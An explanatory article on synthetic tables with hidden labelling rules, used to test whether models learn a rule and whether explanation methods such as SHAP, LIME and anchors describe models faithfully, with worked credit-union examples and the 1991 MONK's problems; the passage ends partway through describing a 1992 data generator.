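# Testing rule learning and explanation with synthetic tables that hide a rule

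## What a hidden rule in a table can test

A synthetic table with a hidden rule is a set of made-up cases, such as loan applicants, that researchers generate by computer and label using a rule they chose. They then train a machine-learning model on the labelled cases, or put the cases in a model's prompt, without giving it the rule. Because the researchers know the rule, they can check whether the model learned it. They can also check explanations of why the model gives its outputs. Researchers used such tables in 1991 to compare learning programs, and in 2026 others trained hidden rules into language models to see whether anyone could recover them.

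Real data do not allow such checks. A bank's records show who repaid a loan, but no column holds the true rule that connects applicants to repayment, and there may be no rule short enough to write down. Explanations are even harder to check. Suppose an explanation of the bank's model ranks income above age. To mark that ranking right or wrong, someone would have to know how the model decides, and anyone who knew that would not need the explanation. Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, identifies this contradiction as the source of the difficulty. Human judgement cannot settle the question either. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, calls the true explanation on real data "fundamentally ill-defined", since a network may rely on shortcuts that no person would think of, meaning simpler or different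 rules that give the right label on most of the data at hand. Artificial data that copy the statistics of a real dataset still lack the function that leads from the columns to the label, as Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, so somebody has to write that function first.

### Rows, labels and features

Each row of the table is a case, and its label is the answer attached to it, such as "approve" or "refuse". The other columns are features, which come in three types in the experiments below. A binary feature has two possible values, such as whether or not the applicant has a guarantor. A categorical feature has several values in no particular order, such as whether the applicant rents, owns a home or lives with family. An integer feature is a whole number, such as age in years. Different types call for different conditions. A condition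 on housing only has to name a value, while a condition on age usually needs a threshold, such as 30. A model can pick the right feature and still put the threshold in the wrong place.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives the standard formal definition of a classifier. Each feature has a domain of values, either categorical or ordinal, and a classifier is a function that maps every combination of those values to a label. The hidden rule and the trained model are both functions of this kind, so one can compare them row by row.

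Most tables also contain noise features, columns that the hidden rule does not use. Barr and colleagues distinguish nuisance features, which are random numbers, from redundant features, which are random mixtures of the columns the rule uses. Redundant features cause more trouble because a model can predict well from them while neglecting the columns in the rule.

### Three comparisons

An experiment with a hidden rule involves the rule, a model and an explanation of the model, and papers do not always make clear which two they are comparing. Comparing the rule with the model shows whether the model learned the rule. Comparing the model with the explanation shows whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes how the model decides, whether or not the model is right. Comparing the rule with the explanation shows whether a reader can work out the rule from the explanation, which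 is called rule recovery.

A table of 200 applicants might hide the rule "approve if the applicant has a guarantor and is at least 30". Suppose 100 applicants have a guarantor, and 95 of those are 30 or older. A model that ignores age and approves all applicants with a guarantor and no others gets 195 of the 200 rows right, or 97.5%, with the wrong rule. Researchers can expose the error by generating 100 new applicants who all have guarantors, half of them under 30. The model gets only 50 of these right. In a dedicated test set like this one, one condition of the rule varies and every row satisfies the others, so the label depends only on the condition that varies.

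What should an explanation of this model look like? A faithful one is "approve if the applicant has a guarantor". It matches the model exactly, and it fails as a statement of the hidden rule, because age and the threshold of 30 are missing. It has to fail. Write R for the hidden rule, M for the model, E for the explanation read as a rule, and d(A, B) for the share of rows on which A and B give different labels. Then

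$$d(E,R) \;\ge\; d(M,R) - d(E,M),$$

because on any row where the model departs from the hidden rule and the explanation agrees with the model, the explanation departs from the hidden rule too. If the explanation is perfectly faithful, d(E, M) is zero and the explanation repeats every mistake the model makes. The reverse case is more dangerous in practice. An explanation that recited the hidden rule word for word would score full marks for rule recovery while misdescribing the model.

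Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, conclude that tests of whether explanations of language-processing systems are faithful should not use the correct labels, since a method ought to explain a wrong prediction as well as a right one. They also separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, make a related distinction between two "ground truths", one in the process that generated the data and one in the model's behaviour, and choose the second.

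In many earlier benchmarks, researchers generated data from a known formula, trained a model on it, and marked down any explanation that disagreed with the formula. *AttributionLab* (2023) objects that the network isn't guaranteed to use the features in the formula. When an explanation disagrees with the formula, the fault may therefore lie with the explanation method or with the model, and the score doesn't show which, a difficulty Rahnama calls the blame problem.

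There are several ways around this problem, each with a drawback. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for explanation methods, pairs synthetic data with neural networks built by hand, so nobody has to guess what a network learned in training. Rahnama favours trained models that are simple enough to read, such as logistic regression, but concedes that an explanation method that succeeds on those may not succeed on a black box. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues change one feature of a row and record how far the trained model's output moves, which gives them a reference even for a model that learned the wrong thing. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) train a rule into a language model and keep the model only if it labels more than 95% of validation rows correctly. They can then treat the planted rule as a description of the model, though how safe this is depends on the rows. The guarantor-only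 model would pass a 95% threshold on its own table but fall far short of it on a table where age and guarantor vary independently.

### Feature attributions

The most common explanation of a model's output on a table is a feature attribution, a list that gives one number for each feature's influence on that one output. The experiments often use two methods of producing such lists, SHAP and LIME.

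Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP. It rests on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its players. The features take the place of the players, and the model's output for one row takes the place of the winnings. Imagine that you know nothing about an applicant. Your best guess at the model's output is its average over all applicants. Now someone reveals the applicant's features to you one at a time, and at each step you revise the guess. How much the guess moves when you learn the age depends on what you already knew, so you repeat the exercise for every possible order of the features and take the average. That average movement is the Shapley value of age for this applicant. In symbols, for feature j,

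$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Here F is the set of all d features, S runs over every set of features without j, and v(S) is the expected output given the values of the features in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before j. With ten features, the sum has 512 terms for each feature, so practical tools often estimate it from samples.

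Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a fixed v, only these numbers satisfy all three of the following conditions. The numbers must add up to the difference between the model's output for the row and its average output. A feature that is absent from the input must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its number must not fall.

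People disagree about the choice of v because v(S) needs some assumption about the features not yet seen. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares an interventional version, which fills in the unseen features without regard to the seen ones, with an observational version, which fills them in as they tend to occur alongside the seen ones. In the loan table, applicants over 30 have guarantors more often than younger ones. For a 45-year-old with a guarantor, observational SHAP gives age a positive number even though the model never uses age, because knowing the applicant's age makes a guarantor more likely. Interventional SHAP gives age zero. Anyone who scored these lists against the hidden rule would prefer the observational one because it names both of the right features, but it includes age only because age and having a guarantor are correlated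 among the applicants. Chen and colleagues call neither version wrong, and recommend the interventional one to a refused applicant who wants to know what the bank's model responds to and the observational one to a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response.

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, takes a different route. It makes many altered copies of the row, obtains the model's output for each, and gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. Then it fits a linear formula g to those outputs by minimising

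$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,$$

where f is the model, z is an altered copy, z′ is the same copy recoded as a list of ones and zeros for parts kept and parts removed, and π is the weight. A cap on the number of non-zero coefficients keeps the formula short, and the coefficients are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues claim only that the formula holds near the row. They add that if the model is strongly non-linear even there, no faithful linear explanation may exist, which is a real worry for rules made of thresholds. SHAP and LIME are closer than they look: Lundberg and Lee showed that one particular choice of weights turns LIME's regression into a way of calculating Shapley values.

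Neither method produces a rule. If a model did learn "guarantor and at least 30", an applicant who satisfies both conditions gets positive SHAP values for both features. Both values would also be positive if the rule were "guarantor or at least 30". Their sizes would differ, but a reader could infer the "and" from them only by knowing how ages and guarantors are distributed in the table. The threshold is missing as well. Interventional SHAP gives such applicants exactly the same value for age whether they are 31 or 45, so finding the threshold would require comparing applicants of many ages to see where the value jumps.

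Attribution methods also disagree with one another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as the reference against which a method measures a feature's effect. Suppose a model has an age threshold of 30. Lowering an applicant's age from 45 to 44 changes nothing, but lowering it to 20 turns an approval into a refusal, so the measured effect of age depends on the reference.

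### Extracted rules

An explanation can also be a rule. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) proposed the *anchor*, a short set of conditions that the row satisfies, such as "education is high school or less", chosen so that other rows that satisfy them nearly always get the same output from the model. The share of those rows that get the same output is the anchor's precision. An anchor can include thresholds and join conditions with "and", but a single anchor can't express an "or". Our applicant might be refused for having no guarantor or for being 22, and each reason has its own anchor, so a reader has to collect several anchors to see the whole rule.

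Marques-Silva and Huang look for the smallest sets of features that logically guarantee the output when fixed at the row's own values, whereas an anchor only makes the output highly probable. The conditions are equalities, such as "age = 22" rather than "age below 30", so they again omit the threshold. Marques-Silva and Huang count a feature as irrelevant to a row's output if it belongs to none of these sets, and they argue that Shapley values can rank such a feature above relevant ones. This can happen because the Shapley value averages the model's output over other rows, where the feature may well matter. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) keeps the Shapley formula but replaces v with a function based on logical sufficiency, and calls the results corrected SHAP scores.

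A more ambitious explanation gives one rule for the whole model. To find such a rule, researchers can fit a small decision tree, a branching series of questions about the features, to the model's outputs. The tree can express everything in the hidden rule, including thresholds, "and" and "or". The usual score is fidelity, the share of rows on which the tree reproduces the model's output. However, a rule can have high fidelity and still misdescribe the model. As an explanation of the guarantor-only model, the full hidden rule has a fidelity of 97.5% on the original 200 rows, even though it includes a feature that the model never uses.

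In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation of one row informative if it narrows down the model's possible outputs on other rows more than the prediction alone does. They prove that SHAP values and anchors are uninformative when the model could be a decision tree of any size, but become informative when the tree has limited depth. Experimenters mostly hide short rules, so they are testing these methods under conditions where the methods can be informative. This makes a poor result hard to excuse, though a good one may not extend to a more complicated model.

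### Self-explanations and white-box readings

A language model can also explain its own output or state in words which rule it follows. Such a self-explanation can express any of the rules above, including thresholds, but it can just as easily express a rule that the model does not follow. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt self-explanations because the model generates them by the same process as any other text, with no access to a record of how it reached its answer, and because asking for an explanation may itself change the answer. They also reject the common test of deleting the words that an explanation cites to see whether the answer changes, because a language model may use background knowledge to give the same answer.

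*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, reports that other models predicted a language model's behaviour better when they had its self-explanations, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points depending on the model. The explanations therefore contain information about behaviour, but with a gain of that size, any single explanation could still be wrong. If a model has learned a planted rule, researchers can check its explanation more directly by comparing the features and thresholds it states with those in the rule.

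All these methods are black-box methods because they can work from a model's inputs and outputs alone. White-box methods also use the model's weights or internal activity. The simplest is the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in the internal representation of each feature. Relevance patching, another method in Pando, also gives each feature a score. Both are attributions, so they don't show thresholds or connectives either. Other white-box methods give different kinds of results. The logit lens translates the model's intermediate states into the words they would produce if processing stopped there. A sparse autoencoder breaks internal activity into many components, which researchers label with short descriptions. Circuit tracing maps which components influence which others on the way to the output.

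None of these readings is a rule, so in Pando a second language model infers one from the readings and ten of the first model's answers. If it infers the wrong rule, the readings may have contained too little information, or the second model may have used them poorly. Zhong and colleagues therefore also measure directly whether a method's scores separate the features in the planted rule from the other features.

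## Building a table with a hidden rule, with a worked example

What a good or bad score on these checks means depends on how the table was built. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, reduce the job to three decisions: which features to include, how those features are distributed and depend on one another, and which rules give each row its label. The builder also has to decide how many rows get each label, how much noise to add, and which rows to keep back for testing.

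### Three features and a rule

Take a credit union whose made-up applicants have three features. Each applicant is a member or not, lives in the north, south, east or west, and is between 18 and 77 years old. All values of a feature are equally likely, and the features are independent, so knowing one says nothing about the others. The hidden rule is:

> Approve if region is north, or if member is yes and age is at least 48.

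The range of ages matters as much as the threshold. A threshold of 48 splits the 60 possible ages into two halves of 30, so the age condition is true as often as it is false. If the applicants were aged 18 to 50, only three of the 33 ages would satisfy it, and a model that approved only applicants from the north would be right on 96.6% of rows.

With ages up to 77, the rule approves the quarter of applicants who live in the north. Of the other three quarters, half are members, and half of those members are 48 or older:

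$$\tfrac14+\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac{7}{16}=43.75\%.$$

A model that refuses everyone therefore scores 56.25%. A model that approves only applicants in the north wrongly refuses the 3/16 of applicants who qualify by membership and age, so it scores 81.25%. A model that approves applicants in the north and all members, whatever their age, wrongly approves a different 3/16 and also scores 81.25%, so the two models can't be distinguished by score alone.

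Now suppose a model has learned the whole rule except that it puts the threshold at 50. It errs only on non-northern members aged 48 or 49, who make up

$$\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{2}{60}=\tfrac{1}{80}$$

of the table, so it scores 98.75%. That is comfortably above the 95% that Pando requires of its models. To catch the error, researchers need a dedicated test set in which only age matters, such as non-northern members aged 43 to 52, with five ages on each side of the true threshold. The model gets two of those ten ages wrong and scores 80%.

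| Model | All rows | Non-northern members aged 43 to 52 | Non-northern applicants aged 48 or over, half of them members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everyone | 56.25% | 50% | 50% |
| Approves only the north | 81.25% | 50% | 50% |
| Approves the north and all members | 81.25% | 50% | 100% |
| Has the threshold at 50 | 98.75% | 80% | 96.7% |
| Follows the hidden rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 80% score depends on the range of ages tested. The same model would score 96.7% on non-northern members of all ages and zero on those aged 48 and 49. A dedicated test set can make an error look larger or smaller than it is, so its score means little unless the researchers report the range it covers.

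### The same error seen through Shapley values

Would an attribution have caught the wrong threshold? Take a southern member aged 60, whom both the hidden rule and the faulty model approve. Count approval as 1 and refusal as 0. Under the hidden rule, the expected output is 0.4375 when nothing is known about the applicant. It is 0.625 given membership alone, 0.625 given age alone and 0.25 given region alone. Membership and age together guarantee approval, so they give 1, while region with either of the others gives 0.5. Because the features are independent, interventional and observational SHAP agree on all these numbers. The Shapley value of membership is

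$$\tfrac13(0.625-0.4375)+\tfrac16(1-0.625)+\tfrac16(0.5-0.25)+\tfrac13(1-0.5)=0.333.$$

The age condition has the same role in the rule and is true equally often, so age also gets 0.333. Region gets −0.104 because living in the south removes one way to be approved. The three values add up to 0.5625, the difference between this applicant's output and the average output.

| | Member | Age | Region |
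|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 48 (hidden rule) | 0.333 | 0.333 | −0.104 |
| Threshold at 50 (faulty model) | 0.326 | 0.356 | −0.107 |

The bottom row doesn't look wrong. Its numbers differ only because 28 ages out of 60 now satisfy the condition instead of 30, which makes being old enough slightly more informative. If the threshold were still 48 but the applicants were aged 16 to 75, 28 ages out of 60 would again satisfy it, and the hidden rule would produce exactly the same numbers. The values therefore reflect how rare it is to be over the threshold. Even a reader who knew the distribution of ages and the form of the rule would need very precise values to work out the threshold. If a SHAP tool estimates its averages from a random sample of 100 applicants, the share aged 48 or over will typically be off by about five percentage points, which is more than the difference in share between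 the two thresholds.

For a southern member aged 49, the attribution to age is still 0.333 under the hidden rule, but it is −0.311 under the faulty model, which refuses this applicant. An attribution can therefore reveal the error at ages 48 and 49, which are also the only ages at which the model's answers alone reveal it.

### Balance and rare branches

The credit union's rule approves 43.75% of applicants, so the labels need no adjustment. Many rules produce less balanced labels. If the rule approved only southern members aged 48 or over, one applicant in 16 would qualify, and refusing everyone would score 93.75%. A common remedy is to remove refusals until half the remaining rows are approvals. This makes the score more informative, but it also changes how the features are related. Every approved applicant is a member aged 48 or over, and approved applicants now make up half the table,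 so the correlation between membership and being 48 or over rises from zero to about 0.32. Rebalancing also creates a shortcut, because approving all members now scores 76.7%, up from 56.25% in the original table.

Which refused applicants stay in the table also matters. An applicant who fails every condition is easy to refuse for the wrong reason, while one who fails only one condition tests whether that condition was learned. The experiments with a fictional welfare benefit depend on this difference.

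Even when the labels are balanced, very few rows may fall under one branch of the rule. Yao, Derksen and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel Tropical Geometry-based Interpretable Machine Learning Method*, hid five rules in a table of 400 rows and labelled a row positive if any of them applied. Each rule joined three conditions, such as "x₁ below 1, x₄ above 2 and x₆ equal to 0". About a third of the rows were positive, but one rule covered only 2% of the table, or eight rows. They designed their network so that people could read rules out of its weights, and it reached 96% accuracy. The rules they read out matched four of the hidden rules, although two of these were merged into one. The network's version of the rare rule had two extra conditions, and Yao and colleagues suggest that the rule's rarity was the reason. Because the rule covered so few rows, this mistake could hardly affect the overall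 accuracy.

### Noise features and the split

A model can score well on the credit union's table by memorising it, because two values of membership, four regions and 60 ages allow only 480 different applicants. If researchers draw 1,000 training rows and then draw test rows in the same way, about 88% of the test rows will be exact copies of training rows. A model that memorised the training table and refused everybody else would score about 95% without learning any rule. One fix is to split the data by combination of values, so that no applicant in the test set also occurs in training.

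Another way to discourage memorising is to add noise features, which are columns the rule ignores. Ten yes/no noise columns raise the number of possible applicants to 491,520, too many for memorising to work well. They also make some bad explanations easy to spot, because those explanations name a column that has nothing to do with the label. Barr and colleagues use their random columns as a baseline, and a feature that an explanation ranks below them deserves a second look. Yao and colleagues included two noise features, and neither appeared in the rules they extracted from the network. In small tables, however, adding more noise features makes it more likely that one matches the labels by chance. If a model uses that feature, the error comes from a coincidence in the data, which is a different problem from being unable to learn the rule.

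### Correlated features

Columns in real tables are seldom independent, though assuming independence simplifies the arithmetic. Suppose that 80% of applicants aged 48 or over are members, compared with 20% of younger applicants. A model that ignores membership and approves everyone who is from the north or at least 48 now scores 92.5%, up from 81.25% in the original table. This kind of correlation helps researchers test whether a model takes shortcuts, but it makes it harder to test whether the model can learn the rule at all, because the training rows contain less evidence for it.

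Barr and colleagues generate correlated columns with a Gaussian copula, which lets them set each column's distribution separately from how the columns vary together. The method draws a set of correlated numbers from a normal distribution, converts each number to its percentile, and looks up the value at that percentile in the column's intended distribution. Ages can then be uniform between 18 and 77 and still tend to rise with income. The user writes a formula that turns the columns into a probability, and a cut-off turns the probability into a label. The 2020 version produced two classes and left categorical and ordinal features for later.

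Barr and colleagues used the generator to test how correlation affects SHAP values. When they gave two features in the formula a covariance of 0.5, the values shrank. This happened because the correlation moved rows into regions where the network's output was high, which raised the average output that SHAP uses as its baseline. When they recomputed the average on uncorrelated rows, the values looked essentially as they had before. A change in the balance of the labels can therefore look like a change in how much the model relies on a feature, so anyone comparing attributions across two tables should use the same reference rows for both.

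### Label noise

A rule applied without error gives consistent labels, unlike human decisions. The simplest way to add noise is to flip each label with a fixed probability. If the builder flips 10% of the labels in both training and test rows, the hidden rule scores 90% and the model with the threshold at 50 scores 89%, so the gap between them narrows from 1.25 points to one. Scoring on clean labels avoids this, and the builder can always generate them from the rule.

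Hind, Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions*, tried two kinds of noise closer to human error. In one, the threshold itself is blurred, as when loan officers disagree about what counts as high debt. The probability that an officer places a value x at or below a threshold t is

$$g\!\left(\frac{t-x}{\tau\sigma}\right),$$

where g is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, σ is the feature's standard deviation and τ sets the width of the blur. In the credit union, with τ at 0.1 and the cut between 47 and 48, an officer would treat a 50-year-old as too young 19% of the time and a 60-year-old almost never. In the other kind, an officer misreads a level as a neighbouring one, such as medium debt as high. Blurred thresholds do the most damage to threshold recovery because the errors fall on exactly the rows that show where the threshold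 is. Random flips spread the same number of errors over the whole table.

### When the data cannot settle the rule

More rows usually help, but in some cases they can't. If the credit union's table had a "coastal" column, with the value yes for every northerner and nobody else, the rule "approve if coastal, or if a member of at least 48" would give the right label on every row that the generator can produce. A model that learned this rule would have made no mistake, so it would be unfair to mark it down for not mentioning the north.

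Researchers can still ask which column a particular model uses. Suppose it uses region. For the southern member aged 60, interventional SHAP gives coastal zero and region −0.104, as before, because it evaluates the model on inland northerners, who appear nowhere in the table. Observational SHAP can't separate the columns and gives each −0.068, and these two values don't add up to the original value. Barr and colleagues found something similar with a trained network. Adding two redundant and two noise features changed the SHAP values considerably, and summing the parts did not recover the earlier values, though the network may also have started using the redundant columns.

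A small table can fit more than one rule by chance. On average, 200 random rows of the credit union's table include two or three non-northern members aged 48 or 49, but about 8% of such tables contain none. On those tables, a threshold of 50 fits every row as well as the true threshold of 48. No table contains rows beyond the range, so "at least 48" and "between 48 and 77" give the same answer for every applicant a table can contain. They differ only for applicants older than 77.

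Differently worded formulas can also express the same rule. The credit union's rule is equivalent to "(north or member) and (north or at least 48)", and to "refuse anyone outside the north who is under 48 or not a member". Since ages are whole numbers, "over 47" means the same as "at least 48". *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) calls two decision trees predictively equivalent if they give the same prediction at every point in the feature space, and notes that the definition extends to any two models.

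In practice, trees that look different often make the same predictions. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, listed all the small trees that performed nearly as well as the best one on several real datasets. On COMPAS, which records whether people released from prison were arrested again, they found about 12,800 trees on average, but only about 2,100 made different predictions and the rest were rearrangements of these. For example, a tree for "member and at least 48" can split on membership first or age first. Gini importance, a popular measure calculated from the tree's branches, ranks the two features differently depending on the order, while SHAP ranks them the same way because it depends only on the tree's outputs. McTavish and colleagues convert each tree to a minimal list of sufficient conditions, an "or" of "ands", which is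 the same for all equivalent trees.

Anyone who scores rule recovery therefore has to compare the rules' outputs rather than their wording. This is easy for the credit union, since a computer can run both rules on all 480 applicants. With many features, the scorer has to convert the rules to a common form or test them on a sample, and a random sample may miss the few rows where they differ.

### Generators that researchers have published

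*Rule-Mining based classification* (Luck, Pallet and Damon, 2017) describes a table much like the credit union's, with two continuous features between 0 and 1, one binary feature and one colour feature with three values. The rule is a decision tree with three classes. For example, a red row belongs to class 0 if x₃ is 1 or x₂ is at most 0.5, and otherwise to class 1. The three classes contain 340, 123 and 37 of the 500 rows, and a second version of the table has about 12% noise.

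Luck and colleagues extracted rules in several ways and passed them to standard classifiers. With rules taken from a decision tree, the best F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 94.7 on the clean table to 78.3 on the noisy one. Part of that fall was unavoidable because the test rows also came from the noisy table and had noisy labels. The hidden rule was the same in both tables, but in one configuration the number of tree-derived rules rose from 19 to 41, with the extra rules describing the noise.

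Their own method mined rules about one feature at a time, and it found none for a branch that joins four conditions. That branch should cover only about 2% of rows if the colours and the binary values are equally likely. They attributed the failure to how the method chose between competing conditions on x₂. Another recovered condition placed x₁ between 0.503 and 0.715, while the hidden rule uses 0.5 and 0.7. They had already sorted the continuous features into ten bins, so no method applied afterwards could have recovered the thresholds exactly.

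They also concede that tree-derived rules had an advantage on a table made from a tree, and that real data rarely match a tree perfectly. Most hidden-rule tables likewise favor methods suited to the kind of rule they hide. On Yao and colleagues' five-rule table, an ordinary decision tree scored 93% and logistic regression 72%, while labeling every row negative would have scored 66%. These scores show a lot about how well each method fits "and", "or" and thresholds, but little about which would do better on a bank's records.

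IBM's AIX360, a software toolkit for explanation methods, includes a table with an explanation attached to every row. The idea goes back to *Teaching Meaningful Explanations* (2018), in which rules applied in a fixed order gave each of 4,520 tic-tac-toe positions a preferred move and a reason for it. *TED* (2018) compares the method to training a new loan officer, whose supervisor shows them past applications with the decision and the reason for each. The toolkit's table holds 10,000 fictional employees with eight features, including position, salary competitiveness and time with the company. Arya and colleagues wrote 25 rules for why someone might be about to leave, such as a long wait for promotion, and the number of the rule that applies serves as the explanation. The eight features allow over 80 million combinations, too many to memorise, but the rarest rules label only 20 rows each.

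When several rules apply to one row, the person building the table has to decide which one counts as the reason. Hind and colleagues used an order of precedence in a related table. They kept the real features of about 10,000 credit applicants and replaced the labels with the output of two rules, which preserves the real correlations between the feature columns while making the rules known. The rules predicted actual repayment with 71% accuracy, so they are only a plausible stand-in for a loan officer.

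AIX360's *Datasets*, a page of the toolkit's documentation, suggests using the explanation column to evaluate other explanation methods. The blame problem arises again here, because the column holds the hidden rule's reasons, not the model's. Training a model on the explanations doesn't solve this problem either. In the simplest version, which Hind and colleagues tested, an ordinary classifier treats each pair of label and explanation as a single class to predict. A correct explanation then means only that the classifier predicted the right rule number, perhaps from a correlated column.

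Language models can now produce both the table and its hidden rule. To build the TabLens benchmark, Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026, *Do You Even Need More Data?*) asked a model for features suited to a task, then for code to generate the rows, and finally for three rules with thresholds. A row is positive if any of the three rules applies. For diabetes, one rule requires glucose above 120 and a body mass index above 30, and another requires age above 50 and a family history. Grushina and colleagues kept every row and did not rebalance the labels, so the share of positives depends on the rules and the feature ranges.

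This is quick and yields realistic tables, but the rules are ones a language model would generate. Grushina and colleagues tested the Qwen models only on tables written by a Qwen model, and GPT-4o-mini only on tables it had written itself. Given a description of the task but no examples or rules, the five models they tested ranked a random positive row above a random negative one 58% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Presumably the models' prior knowledge already matched part of the rule. That suits a benchmark meant to measure prior knowledge, but it makes it harder to show that a model learned a rule from the rows. An arbitrary rule, such as approving everybody in the north, is harder to guess from prior knowledge. Pando avoids hand-picked rules by sampling decision trees at random.

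## Early tests: the MONK's problems and the loan applicant functions

Two early families of tests used rules picked by hand. The older one dates from the second European Summer School on Machine Learning, held at a priory in Belgium in July 1991. In *The MONK's Problems*, Thrun, Bala and colleagues (1991) report how 19 learning programs did on the same three small tables.

### 432 robots and three rules

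Each row describes a cartoon robot by six features. Its head and body are each round, square or octagonal. It smiles or doesn't, and wears a tie or doesn't. It holds a sword, a balloon or a flag, and its jacket is red, yellow, green or blue. There are 432 possible robots. In each problem, one hidden rule determines which robots belong to a class.

| Problem | A robot belongs to the class if | Training robots | Class members among all 432 |
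|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | its head and body have the same shape, or its jacket is red | 124 | 216 |
| 2 | exactly two of its six features have their first value | 169 | 142 |
| 3 | its jacket is green and it holds a sword, or its jacket is not blue and its body is not octagonal | 122, about 5% of them mislabelled | 228 |

In problem 2, the first values are a round head, a round body, a smile, a sword, a red jacket and a tie.

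The test set contained all 432 possible robots with correct labels, so a score of 100% means that the model and the hidden rule give the same answer on every one. Lower scores are harder to interpret because the test set included the training robots, and a program can get those right by memorizing them.

| Learner | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest label for every robot | 50% | 67.1% | 52.8% |
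| ID3 (decision tree) | 98.6% | 67.9% | 94.4% |
| Assistant Professional (decision tree) | 100% | 81.3% | 100% |
| CN2 (if-then rules) | 100% | 69.0% | 89.1% |
| mFOIL (if-then rules) | 100% | 69.2% | 100% |
| AQ17-HCI (if-then rules on features it builds itself) | 100% | 93.1% | 100% |
| Neural network | 100% | 100% | 93.1% |
| Neural network with weight decay | 100% | 100% | 97.2% |

Weight decay is a penalty during training that shrinks weights the network can do without.

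### Why "exactly two" is hard

Expressing the second rule as if-then rules takes 15 statements, one for each pair of features. One is "round head, round body, no smile, no sword, jacket not red, no tie". It needs all six conditions, because dropping any of them would let in robots with three first values or with only one. Some of the statements cover very few robots. For example, only four robots have a round head, a red jacket and no other first value, so a training set of 169 would contain one or two of them on average. Sašo Džeroski, who ran mFOIL, blamed its poor score on these small groups and on the program's preference for short rules.

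Decision trees have a related difficulty. A tree learner usually picks the one feature that best separates the classes, splits the rows on it, and repeats. In problem 2, 31% of smiling robots belong to the class and 34% of the others do, so splitting on smiling alone barely separates the classes. The other features are not much better. The tree learner Assistant Professional produced a tree with 113 nodes.

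That tree's 81.3% is probably not even a partial success. A program that memorised the 169 training robots and answered "no" for the rest would get 354 of the 432 right, or 81.9%. Assistant Professional got 351. Its tree was unpruned and the data had no noise, so it presumably fitted all the training robots, which leaves 182 correct answers on the 263 robots it had not seen. Answering "no" to all of those would have given 185. The program's developers eventually found the rule by studying the test robots themselves.

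Problem 2 is easier for neural networks because a hidden node, a unit between the network's inputs and outputs, adds up weighted inputs and can therefore count. One node can respond when two or more features take their first value, and another when three or more do. Subtracting the second response from the first then identifies the cases with exactly two. A small network can therefore represent the rule, though the scores don't show whether the trained networks worked this way. A rule learner can also learn the rule if it can count. AQ17-DCI, a relative of AQ17-HCI, builds new features from a set of functions, one of which counts the features that take a given value. Using this function, it stated the whole rule in one condition and scored 100%. Problem 2 therefore shows how much depends on whether a learner's language can express the hidden rule briefly, not that networks learn better than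 rule learners in general.

### Six wrong labels

In problem 3, six of the 122 training robots had the wrong label. A program that fits every row must invent exceptions for them, while one that tolerates a few contradictions can keep the simple rule. But a tolerant program can also miss part of the rule. The green-jacket-and-sword branch adds only 12 robots to the class, all with octagonal bodies. A random training set of this size would include about three of them, fewer than the mislabelled rows, so a learner could easily mistake them for noise.

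AQ17-FCLS, another program in the AQ family, was allowed a 10% error tolerance by its operators. Its only rule for membership of the class was "jacket not blue and body not octagonal". This left out a whole branch of the hidden rule, yet the program still scored 97.2%, with 12 robots wrong. The network with weight decay had the same score, so it also got 12 robots wrong, though not necessarily the same ones. In 1993, Bench-Capon used a fictional welfare benefit to study this problem of accurate networks with a wrong rule.

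AQ14-NT did better by filtering the training data. It learned a set of rules, discarded those that covered few rows, removed the training rows that the remaining rules didn't cover, and started again. After two rounds it had recovered both branches exactly. The method assumes that noise forms no strong patterns, but because it discards rules that cover few rows, it could easily have deleted the rare branch along with the noise.

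An advocate of each program, often its creator, ran it for the comparison. Thrun and colleagues regard this as less biased than a comparison by one person with a favourite method. It also gave the advocates some freedom in what they presented. The AQ group had five programs and chose to present the ones better suited to each problem.

### A generator with numbers in it

The robots have no numeric features, so the MONK's problems can't test whether a learner finds a threshold. Agrawal, Ghosh and colleagues (1992) needed numeric features because they worked on business databases, where a company might want to retrieve every customer likely to answer a mailing. In *An Interval Classifier for Database Mining Applications*, they generated a table of people with nine features.

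| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Salary | 20,000 to 150,000 |
| Commission | zero if salary is 75,000 or more, otherwise 10,000 to 75,000 |
| Age | 20 to 80 |
| Education level | 0 to 4 |
| Make of car | 20 makes |
| Zip code | 9 codes |
| House value | range depends on zip code |
| Years house owned | 1 to 30 |
| Loan | up to 500,000 |

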